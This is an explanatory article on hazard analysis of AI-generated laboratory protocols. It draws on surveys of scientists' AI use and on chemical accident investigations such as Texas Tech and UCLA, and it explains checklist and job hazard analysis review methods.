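# Hazard analysis of AI-generated laboratory protocols

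## AI-written laboratory protocols and the idea of hazard analysis

A laboratory protocol is the written recipe for an experiment. It lists the materials, amounts, order of steps, and settings such as temperature and time. An AI-generated protocol is one written wholly or mostly by an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Hazard analysis is the much older practice of examining a job before it starts to find whatever could hurt people and decide what to do about it. Refineries, chemical plants and other process industries carry out and record formal hazard analyses, a practice they call process hazard analysis (PHA). Engineers developed these methods for plants, and it is an open question how well they catch dangers that an AI model has left out of a bench procedure. The dangers considered here are accidents, not deliberate misuse of AI in laboratories.

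An AI-generated protocol can reach the bench in three ways. In the first, a person follows it. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of joining pieces of DNA, with eight to ten variants in each of five rounds. Apart from clarifying questions, the scientists only carried out the variants and uploaded the results. OpenAI chose a harmless experimental system for the study.

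A person often edits the draft first. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision of the output after about a third of their requests. This is only a rough guide to how much editing a protocol gets, because the figure covers all kinds of scientific work and chat logs don't record what someone later crosses out in a notebook.

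Robots can also carry out AI-written protocols. For *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, where machines ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds. A laboratory in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out is called a self-driving laboratory. Software checked every design beforehand to screen out "paper experiments" that read well but that the robots could not perform. As OpenAI describes it, the check covered whether the machines could execute a design, not whether doing so was safe. People still handled the reagents.

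How a protocol gets from the model to the lab affects who can notice a gap in it. A person editing it as a draft reads it critically, but a person following it may read only one step at a time, and if a robot runs it, there may be no human reader.

### How common the practice is

The most relevant figures come from a survey of graduate student researchers at the University of Notre Dame, which *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites as a reason for building a test of AI models' safety knowledge. Over 10% of the students regularly used language models for experimental design and details. More than 30% had moderate-to-high trust in the suggestions, or at least 3 out of 5. The survey covered only one university, and a 3 could indicate fairly lukewarm trust.

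Newer surveys are broader but less specific. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that nearly half of the scientists they surveyed used some form of AI every day, and that the average reported time saving was just under seven hours a week. Hall cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

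Scientists mostly use AI for tasks other than writing protocols. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages in the ChatGPT study. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined some 207,000 research sessions, and data analysis took the largest reported share, at 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). In an informal survey, Rockefeller University's *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, some scientists volunteered that they used language models to write protocols. The finding that half of scientists use AI daily does not mean that half of protocols come from AI. The same surveys do suggest growing pressure on laboratory work, though. About 44% of the scientists in the Codreanu survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical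 experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

### Hazard, risk, safeguard and omission

The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015), a guide for laboratory workers, uses benzene, a common solvent, to explain the basic vocabulary of hazard analysis.

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm. Benzene has at least two, since it causes cancer and is flammable. Both are properties of benzene itself, so the only way to remove them is to stop using it.

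Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. Benzene's flammability is the same hazard in any quantity, but the risk is greater when filling laboratory bottles from a 55-gallon drum than when handling a few millilitres, because a fire is more likely and, with more benzene to burn, would be worse.

A safeguard is anything that prevents an accident or limits its harm. Safeguards for benzene include a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user), gloves, distance from heat sources, and a cap on the quantity.

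An omission is a hazard, limit, safeguard or step that a protocol or review should have stated but did not. For example, a protocol might tell the reader to transfer benzene to a flask without mentioning a fume hood or the maximum volume. A person who follows it may breathe the vapour even if every sentence in the protocol is true.

The American Chemical Society points out that people find it easier to identify hazardous substances and conditions than the hazards of an activity, such as heating chemicals, mixing them, scaling up, or creating secondary products. Safety data sheets cover substances such as benzene but not steps such as doubling the batch, so the hazards of those steps are easier to omit.

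### Why an omission is harder to see than an error

A missing warning in a protocol is harder to notice than a wrong instruction. A Carnegie Mellon University question-and-answer piece on language models in chemistry gives the example of a model that suggests mixing incompatible chemicals. That suggestion is dangerous, but a chemist who reads it can object or check it against a reference. When a warning is missing, the reader has nothing to check and must already know what belongs there.

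Fluent, orderly text makes this worse. Language models are good at reproducing the format of a protocol, such as numbered steps and units, and a reader tends to assume that a protocol that looks complete is complete. *Protocol design*, an individual instructor's course page, describes the characteristic failure as "superficially complete but scientifically naive protocols". *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) documents a small case involving an AI agent that writes instructions for automated laboratory equipment. Most of the agent's errors came from making assumptions where it could have asked the scientist. In one extraction protocol, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. The developers call the results "structurally valid but semantically imprecise", and their automatic check covered structure. An unzeroed balance makes a measurement wrong without injuring anyone, but a structural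 check would presumably also fail to catch a missing quantity limit.

A partial list of hazards can mislead more than no list, because a reader who sees several sensible warnings has less reason to look for others. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scenario in which students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. The answer focused on fire and left out burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour.

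According to *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026), a student who delegates research work to a model may get the result without learning how to produce it or being able to tell whether it is correct. Its examples are literature syntheses and data analyses, but the argument applies at least as strongly to protocols, since students learn what can go wrong with an experiment partly by planning it.

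### Three families of review

The formal ways of searching a procedure for hazards fall into three broad families.

Checklist review compares a protocol with a fixed list of known hazards and precautions. It mainly helps researchers remember the precautions they are supposed to take, which is how the American Chemical Society presents it. It covers only what the people who wrote the list thought to include.

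In deviation-based review, a team considers what would happen if a given step did not go as intended, for instance if a flask got too hot or a reagent went in too early. The team can do this loosely through what-if analysis, by raising and answering "what if" questions. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is stricter, the team generates the deviations systematically from a set of prompts.

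Model-based review works from an explicit model of the system, such as its control structure or its chemistry. Fault tree analysis, for example, starts from one failure and maps the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrongly given, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The American Chemical Society's guide defines fault trees in its glossary, but none of the five tools it sets out for researchers is model-based, and laboratories have had much less encouragement to try this kind of review.

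### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether AI-generated protocols are safe could mean any of the following:

- Does the model know about the hazard?
- Does the protocol it writes mention the hazard?
- Does a review find what the protocol left out?
- Does the person at the bench act on it?

Evidence on one of these is easily mistaken for evidence on another. Safety quizzes and scenarios test knowledge, and even on these, none of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which are now well over a year old, reached 70% on identifying hazards. A quiz also prompts the model to consider hazards, which real requests don't do. A model that can list the dangers of benzene when asked about them may still leave them out when asked only for the steps of an extraction.

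A developer can check directly whether a protocol mentions its hazards. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) uses an AI validator instructed to examine the notes attached to a protocol-based answer and flag missing or incorrect information on hazards, protective equipment, fume hoods and waste. This is sensible, but it depends on the validator's ability to identify hazards, so an answer that omits a hazard passes if the validator misses it too.

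*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) argues that the plausibility of the text is too weak a test of a laboratory agent, and that evaluators should also check whether the biological intent is preserved when the experiment runs. This is a better test of whether the science works, but it is inadequate for safety, because an experiment with a missing warning will usually end without incident, and a protocol can succeed many times before the omission injures anyone.

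Action at the bench is the hardest of the four to observe. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a standard American handbook, gives the person performing the experiment primary responsibility for evaluating hazards, and the supervisor checks and authorises the evaluation. It also explains how warnings can be ineffective, using the example of the safety data sheets that suppliers must provide with hazardous chemicals. Many sheets list every conceivable health effect without saying which ones matter, and most call for self-contained breathing apparatus to clean up spills, even of acetone. According to the handbook, this reduces confidence in the sheets, and laboratory workers may fail to tell highly hazardous materials from nearly harmless ones. So a model that adds every possible caution to every protocol would do well on mentioning hazards but could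 do badly at preventing injuries.

### How a research laboratory differs from a plant

Industrial methods of hazard analysis were known to be hard to apply in laboratories well before language models wrote protocols. After a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University seriously injured a graduate student, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that existing standards for hazard evaluation suited industrial settings and did not transfer to academic research. The CSB asked the American Chemical Society for a guide that would suit academic laboratories, and the society wrote one.

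Plant operators run the same process for years and build up a record of what has gone wrong. A research protocol may be new to everyone in the building, so there is less experience on which to base a checklist. The American Chemical Society defines a HAZOP as a search for departures from the normal design intention, but in an exploratory experiment that intention may still be poorly defined.

Laboratory work is also done on a smaller scale, which the guide defines as using containers that one person can handle easily and safely. The smaller scale limits how much can burn or burst and makes some industrial precautions excessive, but it also puts the person within arm's reach of the flask.

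A plant usually has drawings of its pipes, valves and instruments, and a team from several disciplines to review them. For a bench experiment, the protocol may be the only description of the system, so reviewers have no record of anything it omits. The reviewers may be one student and a supervisor. According to the American Chemical Society, people often skip even the preliminary step of defining which task they are evaluating.

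Finally, laboratory procedures change often, and AI can make them change much faster. The guide recommends that researchers consider how a change to materials, apparatus or procedure would affect safety before they make it. In OpenAI's DNA-joining work, GPT-5 proposed 44 variants of one reaction over five rounds, and 13 variants of the next step in a single batch. Both the system and the changes were benign. A laboratory that worked at the same pace with flammable solvents would have dozens of altered procedures to review, and a formal team study of each one would take far longer than writing them did.

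## What accident investigations found had been left out

After an accident, investigators can compare what a procedure covered with what went wrong. The investigations discussed here identified omissions that have injured people. A review that can't find these omissions is of little use, whether a person or an AI model wrote the protocol. Investigators didn't attribute any of these accidents to an AI-generated protocol, so the findings aren't evidence of what AI models omit.

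### The 2002 study of reactive incidents

A reactive hazard is the potential of chemicals to react uncontrollably, releasing heat, pressure or gas. The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 accidents in the United States from January 1980 to June 2001. Each had such a reaction as its primary cause and serious consequences, such as deaths, injuries, major property damage or an evacuation. Investigators found them by searching more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports. Forty-eight of the accidents killed a total of 108 people.

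Incompatible chemicals, which react violently when they meet, accounted for 36% of the incidents. Runaway reactions, in which a mixture generates heat faster than it can lose it, accounted for 35%. Another 10% involved materials that decompose when struck or heated, and the type of hazard was unknown for the other 19%.

Only 25% of the accidents involved a reaction vessel, while over 65% involved storage tanks, drums, mixers, dryers and other equipment. The equivalent steps in a laboratory protocol are storing the reagents, moving the product and choosing a waste container. A protocol can easily give each of these steps a single line or leave it out.

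Over 90% of the incidents involved hazards already documented in literature available to the chemical industry. Among the incidents for which the CSB had information on causes, it recorded only one that involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. The companies it surveyed did not generally use the available reference works and computer tools to look up such hazards.

Language models are trained on large amounts of published text, so they may well have learned much of what these companies missed. But the 90% figure relies on hindsight. An investigator who knows which two chemicals met can look up that pair, whereas a person or model planning the work has to think of the pair first.

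### Why lists of dangerous chemicals missed most of the accidents

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) rates the instability of chemicals from 0 to 4. US workplace safety regulators had used the two highest ratings to decide which reactive chemicals needed formal safety management. The CSB found that only about 10% of its 167 incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4. About 60% involved chemicals that had no published rating or were rated 0, meaning no special hazard.

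The ratings did badly partly because NFPA designed them to inform emergency crews. They describe how unstable a substance is by itself. They cover its reactions with water but not with other substances, and they do not account for the temperature, concentration or quantity in a particular process.

In 1999, a truck driver arrived at a Michigan leather works during the night shift with a sulfide solution. The supervisor had only ever received one other chemical on the night shift, assumed this was more of it, and sent the driver to unload into that chemical's tank. The two chemicals reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical had an NFPA rating or appeared on the regulators' list.

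At Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995, workers were blending two powders that react with water. Water got into the blender, probably because of a mechanical failure, and the contents began to heat. The material ignited while workers were trying to empty the blender, and five of them died. NFPA rated one of the ingredients 1 and the other 2, which was too low to put either on the regulators' list. NFPA had not rated the blend, although the company that ordered it had rated it 3 in its own safety data sheet.

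The CSB concluded that lists of chemicals were inadequate for regulating reactive hazards, and that regulators and companies should look at combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process. A protocol could have the same weakness if its safety notes cover each reagent separately and omit the hazard when two of them end up in one bottle.

### How few cases the finding on causes rests on

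Among the study's incidents with some information on causes, more than 60% involved inadequate practices for identifying or evaluating hazards, and nearly half involved inadequate procedures for storing, handling or processing chemicals.

These percentages come from a small number of cases, because the CSB had causal information for only 37 of the 167 incidents, which its summary rounds to 20%. More than 60% of 37 is at least 23. The detailed breakdown lists nine incidents with inadequate hazard identification and 16 with inadequate hazard evaluation, or 25 if no incident appears in both groups. The finding rests on 23 to 25 accidents, about one in seven of the full set. The other 130 may or may not have been similar. The 37 are unlikely to be a random sample, because people tend to investigate and write up the more serious accidents.

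This part of the study defined a "cause" as an inadequate safety management practice, and the sources had not used any consistent method for finding root causes. Almost every cause on the list is therefore something that a company did badly. This definition makes poor hazard evaluation easy to find and would tend to exclude a part that simply broke.

### A 2026 analysis with a different ranking

Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, a paper for a risk assessment conference in July, studied newer accidents and got a very different ranking. They used 81 incident summaries that the CSB had published, covering March 2020 to January 2025. The incidents killed 14 people and seriously injured 65. (The paper's conclusion gives the total as 83, but Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Volume 4 of Their Incident Reports Series* (2026) counts 26, 25 and 30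 incidents in the three volumes, which makes 81.)

The researchers broke each incident into a chain of events, decisions and existing conditions. They then chose one primary factor from a list of 18 and recorded any others as secondary. The most common primary factor, in 22 incidents, was asset integrity, meaning the condition of equipment such as pipes and valves. Human and organisational factors came next with 19, followed by operating procedures with 11. Process hazard analysis appeared only as a secondary factor.

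Much of the difference between the two studies could come from their coding rules, so it doesn't show that hazard analysis had stopped mattering by 2020. Al-Douri and colleagues defined the primary factor as the one that led directly to the incident, and a missing analysis rarely does that. If a corroded pipe bursts, the pipe is the direct cause, even if a better analysis years earlier would have led to more frequent inspections. The 2002 study allowed several causes per incident, so it could count both the pipe and the inadequate analysis.

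The two sources also use different categories. The CSB's figure of over 60% combines failures to identify hazards with failures to evaluate them. Al-Douri and colleagues had separate categories for process hazard analysis, "hazard awareness and identification", design, safeguards and management of change. An accident that the CSB would have attributed to poor hazard evaluation could fall into any of these.

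Another reason is that the two studies looked at different accidents. The 2002 study included only uncontrolled reactions, which often take people by surprise. The newer set includes any serious accidental release, such as a leak from a refinery pipe, which can happen without an unexpected reaction. Of the 81 incidents in the newer set, 34 involved maintenance work.

Finally, the summaries are short. The Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Reports Volume 3* (2025) covers 30 incidents in 62 pages. The CSB did not fully investigate these incidents. According to Chemical Facility Security News, the affected companies investigated them, to a lower technical standard than the CSB's. Two pages are enough to identify the valve that failed, but often not to explain whether a review five years earlier should have considered it. In some summaries, the researchers could identify only one factor to code.

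The two studies are consistent, because the newer one mostly describes what failed last and the older one describes earlier weaknesses in management. For AI-generated protocols, the most relevant number in the newer study may be the 11 incidents (14% of the sample) under operating procedures, because that category covers missing, incomplete or incorrect procedures. The comparable category in the 2002 study accounts for 17 of the 37 incidents with known causes, or 46%, but the studies used different rules, so we can't tell whether procedures have improved.

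### The Texas Tech explosion

The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* examines one accident in far more depth than either study could give each of its cases. On 7 January 2010, a compound detonated while a chemistry graduate student was stirring it. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

The student was in his fifth year and had joined a project on detecting explosives about a year earlier. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, which included making and testing small amounts of new, potentially explosive compounds. He had never worked with such materials before and received no formal training in them. He prepared by reading the literature on similar compounds.

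The two professors in charge did not allow anyone to make more than 100 milligrams of a compound. They told some of the students and assumed senior students would tell newer ones, but nobody wrote the limit down. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict 100 mg limit. They thought they should work with "very small amounts" of around 200 to 300 mg.

For about a month, the student and a first-year student he was mentoring made batches of 50 to 300 mg. They needed more to complete all their tests and were concerned that separate batches might differ, so they made one batch of about 10 grams, roughly 100 times the professors' limit. The exact amount is unknown because they never weighed the batch. They did not consult the professors, and no written rule at any level of the university required them to.

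Their reason for scaling up was scientifically sensible. If they had asked an AI model to plan a single batch large enough for every test, it could have done the arithmetic correctly and written a clear procedure in which nothing looked wrong.

The students had also found that small amounts of the compound did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or a solvent, and they assumed that wetting would also prevent this in larger amounts. Nobody checked this with a formal hazard evaluation. When the senior student noticed clumps in the product, he put about half of it in a mortar, added solvent and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He wore goggles for this, then took them off and walked away. He came back to stir the compound "one more time" without putting them back on, and it detonated.

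People in the laboratory chose whether to wear goggles based on how dangerous a task seemed, and several relied on their ordinary glasses. The professors made similar decisions, which set an example. Goggles might have protected the student's eye, but they would not have prevented the explosion or protected his hands.

#### The warnings that came before

The same research groups had experienced two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a reaction began giving off gas with loud bangs. The student running it took it out of its ice bath on another student's advice, and fled when the banging got worse. The lesson reported to the CSB was that she should have stayed nearby to inform emergency responders. The CSB thought the groups could have learned much more from the incident, since nobody had evaluated the hazards beforehand and there was no policy on when students should ask a professor.

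In the other near miss, a student mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor found out by asking about the amount at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into smaller quantities. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but the professor's reaction to 30 grams would not have told him what the limit was. Nobody reported the incident outside the research groups.

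#### What the university's rules did not cover

Texas Tech had modelled its chemical safety plan on a federal standard for laboratories, which deals mainly with the health effects of exposure, such as cancer and poisoning, and has little on fire and explosion. As a result, the plan required written procedures for work with substances that cause cancer, mutations or birth defects, but not for work with explosives. The project's contracts likewise required advance approval for research involving human subjects, animals or recombinant DNA, but not for making explosive compounds.

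The plan made professors responsible for determining the hazards of chemicals generated in their laboratories. However, the university did not train them to do this, explain what an adequate determination would include, or check that they had made one. Safety inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories but had no power to close a laboratory, and often nobody fixed the problems.

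The CSB warns against focusing on the last person to act. Under Al-Douri and colleagues' rules, a coder might well have chosen human factors as the primary cause of this accident, because the student went back without his goggles. The CSB instead found failures at every level, including the funding agency, which had set no safety requirements specific to the explosives work.

#### The limits set afterwards

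All the universities in the programme stopped their work with explosive materials, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. A review board then recommended a maximum of 500 mg, which can injure someone but not permanently, according to the US Navy guidelines from which the board took the figure. The Texas Tech professors would not accept even that risk and set their limit at 50 mg. The funding agency also began to require written procedures and review by outside experts.

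The two limits differ tenfold because the board and the professors, who were dealing with the same kinds of compounds, disagreed about how bad an injury they would tolerate. An AI model could find the Navy's figure in a document, but that figure would not show which limit a particular laboratory had chosen. The model would have had no access to the original 100 mg limit unless someone had supplied it. It could have given a useful general warning that a larger quantity makes an explosion more dangerous, but such a warning is easier to ignore than a numerical limit.

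### The UCLA fire and the Hawaii explosion

On 29 December 2008, a research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air. The plunger came out of the syringe, the liquid caught fire, and the flames spread to her clothes. She was not wearing a laboratory coat. She died of her burns 18 days later. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, fined the university for failures in training and protective clothing, and for not correcting problems that a safety inspection had found about two months before the accident.

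The CSB cites the fire alongside the Texas Tech accident as evidence that physical hazards deserve as much attention as health hazards. The danger of the chemical in the fire was well known, but there were gaps in how to handle it safely, what to wear, and who would make sure that the person doing the work knew both. A protocol that said only "highly flammable, handle with care" would not have filled any of these gaps.

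A postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa lost an arm on 16 March 2016 when a pressurised tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. The laboratory used the mixture to feed bacteria. The Honolulu Fire Department attributed the explosion to a spark from a digital pressure gauge not designed for use with flammable gases. The University of California Center for Laboratory Safety, which investigated for the university, considered a static discharge the more likely trigger.

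The disagreement makes little difference to the main omission, which was that the people involved had not recognised how dangerous it was to store a fuel and the oxygen to burn it in the same tank. Many things could have ignited the mixture. A review of the gauge alone might have led to a better gauge and left the explosive mixture in place. The laboratory also missed a warning when it continued the work after a small explosion inside a smaller tank shortly before the accident.

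### Omissions that recur

Texas Tech is the clearest case involving a quantity limit, which existed but was not in writing. In the industrial data, the CSB recorded inadequate safe operating limits in only three of the 37 incidents with known causes. Such limits may come up less often in industry because a plant's tanks and pipes restrict how much it can make, whereas a student can pick up a larger flask.

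Incompatibilities are common in both settings. They were the largest category in the 2002 study, and the Hawaii tank is a laboratory example. A protocol can list materials that must never be mixed, but a complete one also has to cover containers outside the experiment, such as a waste bottle that someone else has already half filled.

A normally manageable material can become dangerous under conditions that a procedure leaves out. At a warehouse in Arkansas in 1997, sacks of pesticide stood too close to a hot pipe and decomposed. The explosion brought down a wall and killed three firefighters. In 1999, Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania was distilling hydroxylamine, which becomes explosive when highly concentrated, to make a 50% solution. The last recorded concentration in one tank was 86%, and the explosion killed five people. In 2023, argon, a gas that neither burns nor reacts under ordinary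 conditions, escaped into an enclosed area at a plant in Utah and asphyxiated two workers, as the Chemical Safety Board (2026) reported in its fourth volume of incident summaries.

Procedures also tend to omit what to do when plans change. At a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia in 2001, workers abandoned a start-up because of equipment trouble and diverted molten plastic into a waste vessel. The outer layer hardened and blocked the vents, while the core stayed hot and kept producing gas. The vessel failed when workers tried to open it, killing three. The company did not know that the plastic could decompose in this way because it had not identified the hazard during development. Even a fully correct procedure for a successful start-up could have left out this situation. Deviation-based reviews are designed to find such gaps.

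Protective equipment was missing at both Texas Tech and UCLA. It is the easiest safeguard to add to a protocol but among the least reliable, because each person has to choose the right equipment and wear it every time. The CSB therefore places it at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. At Texas Tech, making a smaller batch would have reduced the danger far more than wearing goggles.

### Failures outside any protocol's text

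Many accidents would have happened even with a perfect protocol. Supervision, training and maintenance depend on what an organisation does. The most common primary factor in the 2026 analysis was the condition of equipment, which written instructions don't fix. Five of the human failures that Al-Douri and colleagues identified involved someone leaving out a step of a procedure, which can happen even when the step is written down.

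A correct warning can achieve little if no one acts on it. In May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and 11 people died. Ten months earlier, an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026).

In May 2025, the operations team at an Olin Corporation plant in Texas isolated and tagged a section of piping so that a maintenance worker could open it safely. The worker instead opened a nearly identical section that was still in use, and about 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped. The CSB describes this as part of a trend of accidents in which workers opened the wrong equipment. A similar mistake could happen in a laboratory with rows of similar bottles or gas lines, and a protocol that only says "disconnect the line" would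 do little to prevent it.

A protocol can partly address gaps in supervision and maintenance. It can require a student to stop and get a professor's approval before making more than a stated amount, and it can include inspecting a hose as a step. Texas Tech had neither a written protocol for the compound nor a rule about when to ask for help, so the system worked only if students correctly judged when they needed someone more experienced. An AI-generated protocol could easily have the same weakness, since the person following it may not know enough to question it.

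### What accident records cannot show

Accident records over-represent severe cases. Under the Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule, companies must report an accidental release of a hazardous substance only if it causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The agency received 609 reports from March 2020, when the rule took effect, through February 2026, according to Safety+Health's *‘Safety can’t depend on a badge color’*. Of these, 334 involved serious injuries and 92 deaths. The rule would not require a report of a near miss like the 30-gram batch at Texas Tech.

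Accident records can't show how much more dangerous an incomplete protocol is than a complete one, because nobody knows how many times people have carried out procedures that lacked a quantity limit and come to no harm. The records also omit some accidents. The CSB drew no statistical conclusions about accident rates or trends in its 2002 study because its 167 incidents were only a sample of those that had occurred.

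Most of the evidence comes from industry. The 2002 study excluded laboratories. In the 2026 analysis, 55 of the 81 incidents came from petroleum and chemical manufacturing, and the list of industries includes no universities. In its Texas Tech report, the CSB said it had collected preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, but there was no national system for recording such incidents and near misses. The laboratory evidence in this section consists mainly of three accidents that became well known because they were so severe. They may not be typical of laboratory accidents, most of which are presumably cuts, splashes and small fires.

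Even the industrial records are incomplete. In its 2002 study, the CSB found that a federal workplace safety database contained 70% of the study's reactive incidents but labelled none of them as reactive. Companies had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency only a quarter of the incidents that occurred from mid-1994 to mid-1999. Checklists, AI training data and AI tests based on such records will have the same gaps.

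The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published the fourth volume of its incident record in February 2026, adding 13 incidents for a total of 94. Laboratory safety is one of the agency's advocacy priorities. The CSB issues recommendations but no fines, and as of 1 December 2026 its website listed a chair and one other board member.

The Chemical Safety Board's future funding is uncertain. Congress provided $14 million for the year to 30 September 2026 (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The president proposes no funding for the following year (Chemical Safety Board, *Budget Request FY 2027*). A House bill would provide $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on 12 November.

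Even with better funding, accident records would not include omissions caught in review. When a reviewer spots a missing limit and a scientist adds it before starting work, no accident follows, so investigators have nothing to examine. The records can therefore show which omissions have hurt people, but not how many each kind of review catches.

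## Reviewing a protocol with checklists

In May 2015, the American Chemical Society published the laboratory guide that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked for after the Texas Tech explosion. The board closed its recommendation that August with the status "Exceeds Recommended Action", according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The board judged how thorough the guide was and did not assess whether laboratories that used it had fewer accidents.

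Leggett (2012, *Process Safety Progress*) reviewed 27 safety plans and manuals that university chemistry laboratories had posted online and concluded that they seldom used formal hazard identification and risk analysis.

The task force that wrote the American Chemical Society guide considered several techniques and kept five: checklists, job hazard analysis, control banding, structured development of operating procedures, and what-if analysis. It wanted methods that were easy to learn, could keep up with fast-moving research, and left scientists free to explore. These criteria are mostly about whether researchers would accept a method, and none measures how often it finds hazards. The society later turned the guide into a website (ILPI, 2016).

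The first four methods all resemble lists, in that the reviewer works through a prepared set of items, rows or classes.

### Checklists

According to the guide, checklists are the method that researchers and safety professionals use most. It describes two kinds. A process-based checklist lists the critical steps of a well-defined task. The guide's model is the physician Peter Pronovost's five-step list for preventing infections when hospital staff insert lines into intensive care patients. A behaviour-based checklist is for new or loosely defined work. The user checks, for example, whether a task will involve explosive or acutely toxic materials and, if so, applies particular safeguards.

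Only someone who understands a process well can write a process-based checklist for it. A laboratory would therefore normally have just a behaviour-based checklist for a new experiment designed by an AI model.

The reviewer answers each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", producing a record of what is in place and what needs fixing. The guide's sample checklist for a whole laboratory is five pages long. Its items include whether people can reach an eyewash within ten seconds and whether containers of incompatible chemicals are kept apart. A reviewer who has only the text of a protocol can't answer most of these items, because they are about the room.

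Another sample checklist, for a single process, has questions about whether any part will run unattended and whether there is a risk of explosion or another uncontrolled reaction. The second question is a good reminder, but it doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know how the chemicals behave.

Some of the guide's checklists ask for a risk rating, which the reviewer calculates for each item:

Risk rating = severity × probability

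On the simpler of two scales, severity runs from 1 (no injury) to 4 (life-threatening), and probability from 0 (not present) to 4 (almost certain). Multiplying the two gives a harmless event that is almost certain a score of 4 (1 × 4), the same as a rare event that could kill someone (4 × 1), so both count as "low" risk. To separate such cases, the guide offers a weighted scale with severity values of 1, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless event still scores 4, but the potentially lethal one scores 20, which counts as "high". An almost certain minor injury also scores 20. The guide lets each institution choose its scale, so two universities could rank the same hazards in a different order.

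The guide also reproduces advice from the surgeon Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto*. A checklist should usually have five to nine items, fit on one page and include the steps most dangerous to skip. Testing it in real conditions is essential. The five-page sample is far longer, but it is meant for inspecting a laboratory, not for use during an experiment.

The person using a checklist also needs the authority to act on it. Pronovost's list worked partly because hospital administrators backed nurses who stopped a procedure when a doctor missed a step. A student who answers "no" to a checklist item while reviewing a professor's experiment may need similar backing.

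### Job hazard analysis

A job hazard analysis records the hazards and controls for each step of a task. The guide's suggested uses for it include any process complex enough to need written instructions, which would cover nearly every AI-generated protocol.

The reviewer starts with a description of the task, the equipment and chemicals, and the steps in order. The reviewer also looks up past accidents and near misses in similar work. For each step, the reviewer then identifies the hazards, assigns a risk level and chooses controls. Engineering controls such as a fume hood come first, then administrative ones such as training, and finally protective equipment. The worker and supervisor sign the resulting table, which can easily become the written procedure.

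The guide's completed example is about neutralising an acidic solution. The solution is in a volumetric flask, a narrow-necked flask for measuring exact volumes, and more than half of it is concentrated acetic acid. In condensed form, the analysis is as follows:

| Step | Hazards | Risk level | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer the solution to a beaker, filling it no more than a third | Inhalation, spills, skin contact | Low to moderate | Fume hood, splash goggles, gloves, laboratory coat, spill kit |
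| 2. Put the beaker in an ice bath, stir, and suspend a thermometer in it | Same as step 1 | Low to moderate | Same as step 1, plus a mercury clean-up kit if the thermometer contains mercury |
| 3. Slowly add a sodium hydroxide solution while monitoring acidity | Heat from the reaction | Moderate | Same as above, plus stirring, a large enough beaker, and a pause to cool if the temperature nears 90 °C |
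| 4. Allow time for cooling and for gas to escape, then transfer to a labelled waste container | Same as steps 2 and 3 | Low to moderate | Same as steps 1 and 2 |

Step 3 includes a numerical limit and an emergency plan, both of which the procedures in the accident investigations often lacked. If the worker can't control the heat, the plan is to lower the front of the fume hood, leave the room and tell the supervisor.

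Some of the most important information is outside the table, in the supervisor's comments box. The supervisor warns against ever neutralising a solution in a volumetric flask, because the narrow neck restricts the escape of heat and gas and the contents can shoot out. Step 1 is to move the solution to a beaker, but it doesn't include the reason, so a student in a hurry might skip it. The supervisor also points out that concentrated acetic acid is flammable, a hazard that isn't listed for any of the four steps.

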